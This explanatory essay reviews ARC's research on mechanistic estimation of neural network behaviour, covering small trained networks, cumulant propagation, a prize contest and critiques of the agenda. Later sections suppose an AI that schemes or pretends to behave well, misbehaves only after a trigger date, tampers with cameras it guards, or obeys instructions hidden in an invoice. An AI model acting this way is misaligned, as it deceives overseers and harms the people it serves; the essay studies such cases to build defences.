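- If $x_1$ lies between these values, both neurons are above zero and $\Delta=(Ap+Dq)\,x_0-(A+D)\,x_1$.

The network can give a wrong answer only when both neurons are above zero. It would always be right there too if $Ap+Dq$ equalled $A+D$, because $\Delta$ would then change sign exactly where the two numbers are equal. In the trained network, the two sums agree to about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$). A negative $x_0$ gives three more regions of the same kind, for six in all.

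The error rate follows from geometry. If we plot $x_0$ against $x_1$, the correct dividing line is the diagonal. A mismatch of one part in 2,048 tilts the network's line away from the diagonal by 1/4,096 of a radian where both numbers are positive, and by the same amount where both are negative. The two tilts add up to 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of $2\pi$, so the network should be wrong about once in $2\pi\times2{,}048\approx13{,}000$ sequences. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as well as this handful of calculations does.

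ARC counts the surprise of the explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of the two coefficients in $\Delta$ is larger in each of the four regions with only one active neuron
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, and the explanation leaves almost no surprise in the behaviour. The middle item looks like double counting, because in those four regions the ratio of the coefficients is the size of one of the weights between the neurons, which ARC has already compared with 1. Dropping it would lower the total to 36 bits without changing the conclusion. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.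 But nobody has measured that amount, so calling even a ten-weight network "fully understood" is partly a judgement.

### Why understanding stops at about 32 weights

ARC got this result mostly by checking regions one at a time. That doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, and a recurrent network gets deeper with each number added to the sequence. The surprise of such an explanation would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, so the explanation couldn't count as full understanding. The calculation would also take more computation than sampling.

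| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a network ARC built by hand | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partial |

The 32-weight network is already too deep for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation. ARC found approximate symmetries that let it treat several regions alike, and the resulting accuracy estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding.

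The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, which gives it far too many regions to check. ARC looked for features instead, as most interpretability researchers would, and found two neurons that together keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds the previous maximum, or zero if it doesn't. The other holds the previous maximum, which it updates at each step by adding the first neuron's last value. If the network reads 4, 9 and 2, the first neuron holds 4, then 5, then 0, while the second holds 0, then 4, then 9.

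A third neuron holds approximately the largest number so far minus the newest number. Two more hold a similar difference, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the lowest maximum you can get by leaving out one number. In the sequence 4, 9, 2, 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, while leaving out any other number gives 9. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needs 22 neurons instead of 16.

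ARC considers this explanation incomplete, although many interpretability papers would stop at five readable neurons and a working algorithm. Most of the other 11 neurons connect strongly to many others and don't form a tidy circuit. ARC can't match most of the trained neurons to those in the network it built by hand, so it doesn't know whether the trained network uses the same algorithm throughout. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and it hasn't worked out how the approximation errors affect the answer. As a result, the explanation doesn't predict an accuracy of 95.3% rather than, say, 85%.

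In January ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough and invited other researchers to try. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests making many variants of the network by adding noise to its weights and measuring the average error across them.

Gross and colleagues have proved bounds for larger trained networks, so some kinds of rigorous result are possible beyond 32 weights. But a bound that overstates the error rate nearly sixtyfold would fail ARC's test, because a few thousand samples give a much better estimate.

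### Random networks

Every network has random weights before training starts. ARC hopes to begin with a method that works at that point and then learn how to update it with each step of training. It compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* deals with the base case for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) alone, without attention. The inputs are standard normal, and each weight comes independently from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width (the number of neurons per layer). ARC's method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over all inputs, whereas most earlier theory about random networks fixes an input and averages over possible weights.

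#### How cumulant propagation works

The method is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The researcher picks a maximum order $K$ and then proceeds as follows:

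1. Write down the cumulants of the input. The means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. Update the cumulants for the multiplication by the first weight matrix. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from those of its terms.
3. Update them for the non-linear step. This requires an approximation. The method replaces ReLU with a series of polynomials suited to each neuron's mean and variance, keeps the first few terms, and calculates the new cumulants up to order $K$.
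4. Do the same for every later layer, then read off the means of the output.

A small example shows how much each kind of cumulant contributes. Two standard normal activations with a correlation of 0.6 each pass through a ReLU. One result is subtracted from the other, and the difference passes through another ReLU. The true average of the final output is 0.178.

Tracking only the means gives an estimate of 0, because the difference averages 0 and ReLU leaves 0 unchanged. Including the variances but ignoring the correlation gives 0.329, and including the covariance as well gives 0.227. The remaining error arises because the difference isn't normally distributed, and higher-order cumulants describe how it deviates from normal.

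The approximation works much better in a wide network, because each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions. Their total is nearly normal, so the low-order cumulants describe most of its distribution. High-order cumulants would also need a lot of computation. For 256 neurons, a full table of second-order cumulants has 65,536 entries, a third-order table has about 17 million, and a fourth-order table has over 4 billion. ARC found a way to store the larger tables in factorised form, which reduces the computation by roughly a factor of $n$.

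The method also needs a less obvious refinement. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as a network gets wider, so a short polynomial series approximates it well. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, so cutting the series short there leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. ARC therefore calculates such terms separately, by expanding powers of ReLU as well as ReLU itself. When ARC left out this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling with width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the team discovered these details only because its goal was to beat random sampling, which is a good argument for having a numerical target.

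#### What ARC proved and measured

Sampling achieves a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, since it needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and each takes about $n^2$ operations. ARC proved that its basic method can match this, and that the factorised version needs time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is less by a factor of the width. The result has several conditions:

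- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The non-linear steps are polynomials. ReLU isn't one, though ARC believes the proof can be extended.
- The target $\varepsilon$ can't shrink faster than every power of $1/n$.
- For the faster result, $\varepsilon^2$ must be at most of order $1/n^2$. At width 256, that means an accuracy that would take a sampler very roughly 65,000 runs or more.
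- The error is an average over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network may be worse.

The theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any given width. ARC therefore tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

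The advantage shrinks with depth, from around a thousandfold with 2 hidden layers to between tenfold and a hundredfold with 4. With 8, the factorised version does worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4. ARC conjectures that the error grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, so a deeper network would have to be proportionally wider to keep the same bound. ARC doesn't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high.

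#### Why the method doesn't carry over to trained networks

Cumulant propagation assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from normality. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and there are far too many candidates to track them all. ARC hopes that advice, updated at every training step, could be used to identify which ones matter. This is the inductive step in its analogy, and ARC expects it to be much harder than the base case.

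Small models have already been trained with such estimates. According to the wide-MLP paper, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. ARC trained a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16 by minimising a loss calculated without sampling. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are random.

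The two records are for different kinds of problem, so they don't show ARC advancing along a single scale from 32 weights to 300,000. Random weights contain noise but no mechanism, which is why cumulant propagation handles them well. The 32-weight network has so little noise that ARC could explain it almost entirely by its mechanism. A large trained network has both, and they interact. ARC doesn't yet have a method for the 432-weight network, the smallest of these examples where it would have to deal with both at once.

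The results on random networks address one of the obstacles Gross and colleagues faced, the structureless noise that loosened their bounds. ARC has shown that, for some networks made entirely of such noise, an estimate can account precisely for how the noise cancels out, using less computation than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the general approach to other random problems, alternating exact calculations with steps that simplify the result before it grows too large.

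ARC conjectures, much more broadly, that a mechanistic method can match *any* way of estimating such a quantity if the method has access to the process that selected the network's weights. If this is true, the wide-MLP paper points out, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play any games.

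### Rare outputs

Estimating averages is mainly a step towards low probability estimation, which is closer to what safety researchers need. ARC first tried this on trained models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformer language models would produce particular words that were too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

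Two methods for estimating the probability of a rare output have been compared with plain sampling. **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that lead to the output, then corrects for having searched. If the search makes such inputs a thousand times more common, each one counts for a thousandth. **Activation extrapolation** fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends it into the tail. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better. However, importance sampling requires someone to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which nobody could do if the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048.

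The 2026 paper returned to the problem, this time using random networks. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the activation exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of passing the test. ARC then compared cumulant propagation at $K=3$ with sampling, using about 5,700 samples so that both methods took a similar number of operations. For events rarer than about one in 5,700, sampling does worse than guessing zero. For events a hundred times rarer, or about two in a million, cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30%. It was more accurate than every alternative ARC tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

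ARC's plan needs an estimator that does far better than sampling on rare events, and here one does. But these rare events are easy to estimate from the middle of the distribution, because in a wide random network the tail is nearly a continuation of it. If a model behaves well until 2032 and then misbehaves, its tail comes from a specific mechanism, which may leave no trace in the cumulants ARC tracks.

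### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC was confident that other people could improve on its algorithms, so in May 2026 it launched a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also encourages contestants to use language models, partly to see how much the models can contribute to its research.

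| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8\times10^{10}$ | – |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.7\times10^{11}$ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2\times10^{12}$ | $100,000 |

Each round's budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists separate prizes for the best scores and the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that the algorithmic prize will go to new mechanistic ideas, and that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling or finely tuned constants.

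There are no official rankings yet. The public leaderboard doesn't decide the prizes. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) asked whether contestants could tune their programs to the public networks, and the organisers replied that they would rerun selected entries on entirely new ones. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the Phase 1 reruns are still in progress and Phase 2 entries are due by 17 October 2026.

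The organisers write in the same notice that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". They made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

#### What contestants say they did

The contestants' self-reported write-ups give more detail. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarised the public ones with help from a language model. The public write-ups are a biased sample, since people competing for the score prizes had a reason not to publish. One contestant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

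Cumulant propagation did badly at 32 layers. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a version that tracks only means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Another contestant tested ARC's third-order method and found that the error grew by a factor of 3.1 from 4 to 8 layers, 7.9 from 8 to 16, and 11.8 from 16 to 32. One explanation is that small errors in the means don't fade as they pass through the network, so they accumulate.

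Several of the best documented entries used quadrature, averaging over a fixed set of well-chosen points. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. Contestants could therefore account for an input's length exactly and only had to average over its direction. They replaced random directions with a Kerdock set, a list of 66,048 directions spread very evenly through 256-dimensional space. One team reports that independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a Kerdock set.

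The list of directions is the same for every network, so making it requires no understanding of any network's weights. That part of these entries is just a cleverer way of sampling, and for safety purposes it has the same weakness as ordinary sampling.

But many of the programs did analyse the weights to use less computation. A quick approximate calculation can identify neurons that are almost always off, which the program can skip, and neurons that are almost always on, which it can treat as simple sums. This rough mechanistic analysis leaves more of the budget for sampling the neurons that could go either way.

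Team Puffi, whose entry ranked highest among those with write-ups, also calculated the average activations at layer 9 analytically. It used the difference between these and the sampled averages to correct the sampled result at the last layer. The team says this reduced the error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Analysis of the weights therefore improved modestly on quadrature alone.

Team Puffi also submitted a program that doesn't sample. It adds a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants to ARC's third-order method. The team reports 77% less error than ARC's third-order method and 48% less than its fourth-order method, which takes about 200 times as much computation as the team's program. This result is the clearest sign that ARC was right to think its methods could be improved. The program's error was still about eight times that of quadrature on the same networks.

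Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors lower than any published technique can account for. jamesrahenry reports that the organisers removed both after a final rescoring and gave no technical explanation. ARC had warned from the start that contestants could cheat the program that counts operations, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

Phase 1 is evidence that mechanistic estimates of deep random networks were not easy to find. Contestants had large prizes, a precise target and help from language models, yet the organisers found that the leading methods were mostly forms of sampling. ARC's conjecture is about what is possible, so one summer's results don't refute it. The networks were also unfavourable to ARC's method, with a ratio of layers to width of 1 to 8, compared with 1 to 64 in the four-layer networks on which ARC had beaten sampling.

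In Phase 2 the ratio is 1 to 64 again, so if ARC's conjecture about depth is right, cumulant propagation should do much better. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a self-reported August write-up of an early entry, describes an estimate that weights propagated means and covariances at 0.75 and sampling at 0.25. The entry used only about 9% of the permitted computation, so it is weak evidence about which approach would win with the full budget.

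## Whether explanations of large trained models can be found at an affordable cost

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* deals with random networks, which have no learned structure to find. For frontier models, which have a great deal of it, ARC needs an algorithm that can turn that structure into an explanation.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano splits the hope that this will work into two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a regularity isn't much harder than finding it, which he considers less likely than not.

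### Does every regularity have a reason?

Christiano argues for the existence claim from the history of mathematics and physics. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls, expecting them to spread evenly over the table, but they gather towards one side. Or suppose a simple search program solves 99% of a set of puzzles when a rough calculation predicted 1%. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict the result approximately. He thinks neural networks differ from these systems only in being far more complicated. He can currently measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but he can't calculate that rate from how the model works.

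The Alignment Research Center gives an example from number theory. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. A remainder of 3 is more common, in a sense that mathematicians can make precise, even though neither remainder has an obvious advantage. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this bias, but they can prove that the bias exists only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

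This record is less impressive because people remember the puzzles they solved and choose which ones to work on. A critic in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture argues that most true statements in mathematics are arbitrary. For example, someone might run a complicated cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) for 15,000 steps and find that it hasn't stopped. There may be no shorter explanation for this than the run itself. Mathematicians ignore facts like this and study attractive ones, which may be attractive partly because they have explanations.

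ARC replies that it expects reasons only for results that are far too unlikely to be chance, given the number of possibilities. That answers the automaton example, since nobody had grounds to expect it to stop, but it doesn't fully answer the selection problem. The survey of Wikipedia's unsolved problems by Christiano and his co-authors is a partial check, because they chose their sample at random. But every problem on the list had already attracted mathematicians, and the team judged its own arguments. Trained networks are selected for performance instead, and nobody knows whether that favours things with reasons as strongly as mathematicians' taste does.

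David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, offers a possible exception involving Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four.

The presumption of independence does badly here. There are $2^{4096}$ ways to fill a 64-by-64 grid, and two random rows agree in exactly half their places about 9.93% of the time. With 2,016 pairs of rows, treating the pairs as independent gives an expected number of

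$$2^{4096}\times 0.0993^{2016}\approx 10^{-789},$$

so there should be none. But one does exist, and for a simple reason. Write out a 32-by-32 Hadamard matrix four times to make a larger square, then flip every sign in one of the copies.

Doubling covers only some sizes, and Matolcsi says ARC found no simple argument that covers them all. That more or less commits ARC to believing that the conjecture is either false or true for a simple reason nobody has noticed. He calls this an awkward foundation for a plan to align AI. The conjecture is a better test of the existence claim than the cases people remember because they were solved, but one unsolved conjecture doesn't refute the claim.

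### What a counterexample would look like

ARC's formal conjecture concerns reversible circuits in which no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. A counterexample would require an infinite family of such circuits whose shortest checkable reasons grow faster than any polynomial in circuit size. A single circuit wouldn't be enough, because the conjecture allows the length to be any polynomial.

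The conjecture requires less than an ordinary explanation. The checking program only has to detect structure that could make the property true. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$. About $2^n$ distinct cases remain, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of breaking the property, so the property holds with a probability of about 37%. The program may have to accept this structure as a reason the property could hold, even for circuits where the property is false.

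The evidence so far is favourable but slight. The Alignment Research Center reports that when its researchers randomly sampled small circuits with the property being studied, the structure responsible for the property was immediately obvious. This might not hold for larger circuits.

ARC had earlier tried an easier problem about triangles. In an example with three groups of 10,000 points, each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of 1%. This gives about three million connections and a million triangles. The number of triangles typically varies by only a couple of thousand, so a network with far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that when the groups are large enough, every such coincidence has a short explanation that a program can check in time proportional to the number of connections. ARC found the proof uninteresting because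 the setting was too simple to allow much variety, and it moved on to circuits.

Disproving the conjecture for circuits would be very hard. A commenter noted that anyone who presents a family of counterexamples has to prove that every member has the property, and that proof could then serve as the short reason. ARC replied that an indirect argument might still work if it showed that a counterexample exists without identifying one. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, whose author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, points out that a disproof would also settle the most famous open problem in computer science by showing that P and NP are different. ARC doesn't expect a proof of the conjecture either. We are therefore likely to learn more about the existence claim from trying to explain particular systems than from mathematics.

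*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) brings the conjecture closer to large trained models by replacing the circuits with very wide random neural networks. The outputs of these networks are nearly independent only if the activation function averages zero over standard normal inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so the usual networks would have to be modified to qualify. The networks may also have to be exponentially wide. The paper leaves open whether its version of the conjecture is true.

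### The price of finding a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has long regarded the claim that explanations can be found efficiently as the weaker part of the argument. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls the search for explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is "no simple intuitive story" for why it should be feasible.

Christiano again argues from history, here that explanations of large trained models are practical to find. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting facts by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds much more complicated things. He hopes it could find their explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

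Christiano describes this as a claim about how the compute needed for training and for explaining grows, and small differences in growth matter a great deal. Suppose training takes $10^{26}$ operations. If explaining always takes twice as many, a rich developer can pay for it. If the compute for explaining grows as the training compute to the power 1.1, explaining takes about $10^{28.6}$ operations, as many as 400 training runs. If the power is 1.5, it takes $10^{39}$, as many as ten trillion training runs. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

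There is little direct evidence that any method will find explanations of large trained models at an affordable cost. ARC still can't explain its tiny 432-weight network, and Nanda's team met practical obstacles in large models. These failures are only weak evidence against the claim that the cost can be affordable, because they mostly reflect human effort, while the claim is about an automated search that nobody yet knows how to set up. But ARC has no successes to support the claim either.

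### Scrambled programs

Cryptography gives a more principled reason for doubt. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing useful, and Winer of ARC says most cryptographers believe this is possible. In the standard formal version, if you scramble one of two programs that are the same size and always give the same outputs, no feasible analysis of the result can reveal which one you started with.

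Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore a way to obfuscate a reversible circuit, the same kind of circuit that ARC uses in its conjecture. They make many small random changes to the circuit, none of which affects what it does. Their construction relies on unproved assumptions, but it shows how an explanation could exist and still take too much computation to find.

The circuit that flips every bit has ARC's property for an obvious reason. If the circuit is scrambled without changing what it does, there is still a short reason it has the property. That reason is the original circuit plus a list of the changes, and a program can check it by making the changes again. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit can't feasibly find that reason. They can run the circuit on many inputs and see it flip every bit each time, but they can't rule out an exception among the inputs they haven't tried.

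A network's weights could encode a scrambled program, so no method can explain every possible set of finished weights with a feasible amount of compute. This worst case doesn't imply that ordinary training scrambles anything, and researchers do find readable features in finished models. But ARC wants a method that would still work if a model's weights had come to obscure what it does, so it plans to watch the training, which would provide the equivalent of a list of the changes that scrambled the program.

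The same point helps answer an objection in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, that the plan sounds like a bet on P = NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find any solution that it could quickly check, and most computer scientists believe that it can't. The reply in the thread was that the plan may well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. ARC's formal claim about how long it takes to find an explanation supports that reply, because it allows the explaining algorithm as much time as the training took. If a developer needed a thousand years of searching to find a network, the explainer would get a thousand years too, so it wouldn't have to quickly find something that was slow to find. The objection would be much stronger against a method meant to explain any finished network from its weights alone.

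### What developers would have to supply

ARC describes an explaining algorithm that starts from the same random seed as the training, so it can follow every change to the weights. A developer has all of this information but can't easily hand it over afterwards. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200 petabytes. Running the explainer alongside training would be more practical, but the developer would have to install it before training begins and provide the extra computation throughout.

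Matolcsi notes that by the time ARC has a working method, a developer may only be adding further training to a years-old base model, not training new ones from scratch. The explainer would then have missed the period when most of the model's structure formed. As Matolcsi understands ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model.

A willing developer could supply what ARC needs, but persuading one today would be hard because ARC has no explainer to run.

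### Matolcsi's critique

Matolcsi left ARC because he became very sceptical of its agenda, and in 2025 he published his reasons with ARC's support. He puts the full plan's chance of success at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He warns that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu thought about the plan.

He begins with the language in which ARC would write explanations. Nobody has created a formal language for heuristic arguments, and he thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. When he wrote this, ARC had put that project aside to concentrate on neural networks.

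His biggest worry is what he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 follows the word "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include the pattern as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, "this model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" might be accepted as one, and the explanation would then be useless for catching a model that only pretends to behave nicely.

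In 2025, ARC planned to give the explainer a limited amount of computation and a scoring rule that reflected how important each thing was to explain, rather than draw a line between what needed explaining and what didn't. Matolcsi's example of what could go wrong is a model that represents the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. If the scoring rule rewarded the connection, the explainer might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which isn't in the model, before it reached anything to do with deception.

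A defender of the agenda replied that training already solves a similar problem, since gradient descent determines which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general without anyone specifying them. If the score for explanations mirrored the training process, the explainer would treat "Obama follows Barack" as basic because the model does, but not deceptive behaviour, which the model derives from other things.

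The reply to this is the most serious point in the discussion. Training can allocate a network's capacity according to what improves performance. But a scheming model and an honest one may perform equally well in training, so knowing which one you have doesn't help explain the performance. The explainer would still have to devote capacity to the scheming, but none to the countless other features of the model that are equally irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi doesn't see what scoring rule could achieve that.

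A reliable catastrophe detector might help, even if it were too slow for everyday use. ARC could ask why the detector rarely raises an alarm and work backwards to the parts of the model that matter for the answer. Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for working backwards.

Matolcsi then argues that if an AI solves problems by running code, searching the internet and talking to people, an explanation of its success has to cover why those things work. ARC answered that the explanation needs only as much information as the model has. He never understood how that fits with explaining what really happens, rather than what the model predicts will happen.

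Explanations that refer to goals cause similar trouble. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. Suppose an AI has to guard a diamond, and we explain that the cameras will keep showing it because the AI is competent and wants them to. That explanation fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

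A final difficulty is that a language model spends most of its training learning to predict text, long before it is given a task such as guarding something. The explainer would also have to start during that early stage, and produce an explanation general enough to convert later into an answer about any behaviour of interest.

### The replies, and how much of them ARC has published

One ARC researcher replied that a formal framework good enough to apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. After more thought and discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic use of the framework for alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

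Someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, gave a much bolder reply in 2026. He wrote that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, and that they are easier to prove wrong. The main change is that the explainer no longer has to choose what to explain. A network with a trillion weights should have a single explanation of roughly a trillion numbers that covers everything the network has learned. The explanation leaves out patternless detail, which the estimator handles by using more computation on each question.

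ARC has also become much stricter about brute facts, which are facts accepted without explanation. It once expected to accept some results of pure calculation this way, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. That was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" might have been accepted without explanation too. ARC now wants to explain everything inside a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about outside data, preferably simple ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the world.

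If this works, it answers the objection about scheming, because the machinery for scheming is learned structure like any other, and a complete explanation would include it without anyone having to single it out. But this answer requires explaining everything a frontier model has learned, so the agenda depends even more on the claim that explanations can be found with a practical amount of compute. According to the reply, the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The guarantee also still has a gap, because ARC wants the explanation to be good enough for typical questions, and machinery that stays inactive in almost every context hardly affects the answers to those.

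ARC has published part of this. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the formal statement, with a single explanation and an estimator that improves with more computation. Winer's overview sketches how ARC might handle real data. The more detailed answers to Matolcsi are only in comments under his critique. None of these texts contains a working method for finding an explanation. Christiano says he plans to write more over the coming months. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the update.

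### Paying for memorised facts

A language model predicts text well largely because it has memorised an enormous amount. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjecture argued that any explanation of its performance would therefore consist mostly of knowledge and include comparatively little that resembles reasoning. ARC agrees that an explanation would contain memorised facts, and expects the explainer to learn them from the data, as the network did.

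Having to include the facts a network has learned doesn't by itself put an explanation over ARC's limits on size and compute. The explanation may be as large as the network, which has room for those facts, and relearning them should take about as much compute as learning them did, which ARC already allows for. It is harder to separate the facts, which the explainer may learn from examples, from the machinery that uses them, which it has to analyse without trusting examples, because a language model stores both in the same weights.

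Winer describes a simple case in which the separation is easy. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve whose spread is known but whose centre isn't, and we want to know how often an input exceeds a fixed threshold that happens to lie three standard deviations above the true centre. The answer is about one in 740. We could count how often this happens in a sample, or use the sample to estimate the centre and calculate the frequency from that. Counting needs about 70 times as many examples for the same accuracy. However, the accuracy of the calculation depends on how well a bell curve describes the inputs, and nobody has such a simple description of what people type into a chatbot.

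ARC would have to learn a description, and the 2026 reply acknowledges that this brings back the problem of allocating capacity, because ARC would need some way to choose which facts about the world to include. The proposal is to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, on the grounds that training can't have taught the model anything more. ARC could also use a second network to generate realistic inputs, which would make the question purely mathematical. But as an ARC researcher pointed out in the 2025 discussion, that network has also learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain it too.

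## Whether a guarantee about a network would show that it is safe

Suppose someone does explain a frontier model well enough to prove something about it. The theorem would have the form

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[B(M_\theta(x))=1\big]\le\delta.$$

Here $M_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, $D$ is a distribution of inputs $x$, and $B$ is a test that returns 1 if an output has an unwanted property. A proof shows that the probability of such an output is at most $\delta$, while a mechanistic estimate only estimates that probability. Both require someone to choose the network, the inputs and the property, and correct mathematics doesn't ensure that those choices are right.

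Suppose a company's AI agent reads staff emails and files and must not send confidential data outside the company. Suppose also that the company has a flawless proof that the agent never emails a confidential file to an outside address, whatever an employee asks.

Even if the theorem is true, the agent could still leak data by pasting figures from a file into a web search, because the property covers only email. It could also obey an instruction that a supplier has hidden in an invoice, because the proof covers only requests from employees. And if the company rounds the weights to fewer digits to save money, or trains the agent further on company documents, the theorem doesn't cover the resulting network, which is different from the one in the proof.

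Ordinary testing has the same gaps, since a tester also has to pick a network, some inputs and something to look for. But a person reading test transcripts might notice the strange web search even though nobody had listed it as a leak, while a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down.

### Catastrophe has no definition

The existing proofs avoid this problem because they bound accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as finding the largest of four numbers, where a line of code can check the result. No one has a comparable check for whether a network's behavior would be catastrophic.

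When Filan raised this on AXRP, Gross said he thought it was a much smaller problem than finding proofs. He would start with a weak stand-in for safety, such as whether another large model judges the output safe. He wouldn't rely on that verdict, but a short enough proof that the outputs pass would show which parts of the model make them pass, and he hopes the same parts matter for real safety. Filan objected that an output can look good without being good. Gross answered that understanding what makes it look good would help people spot the difference. That only works if the proof is short enough to understand, which he doesn't expect for models as companies deploy them.

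ARC's stand-in is its catastrophe detector, the team of AI models that investigates outputs. ARC wants to estimate how often the detector would raise an alarm, because it expects that investigating an output might take much longer than producing it. If the detector took little computation, a developer could run it on every output instead.

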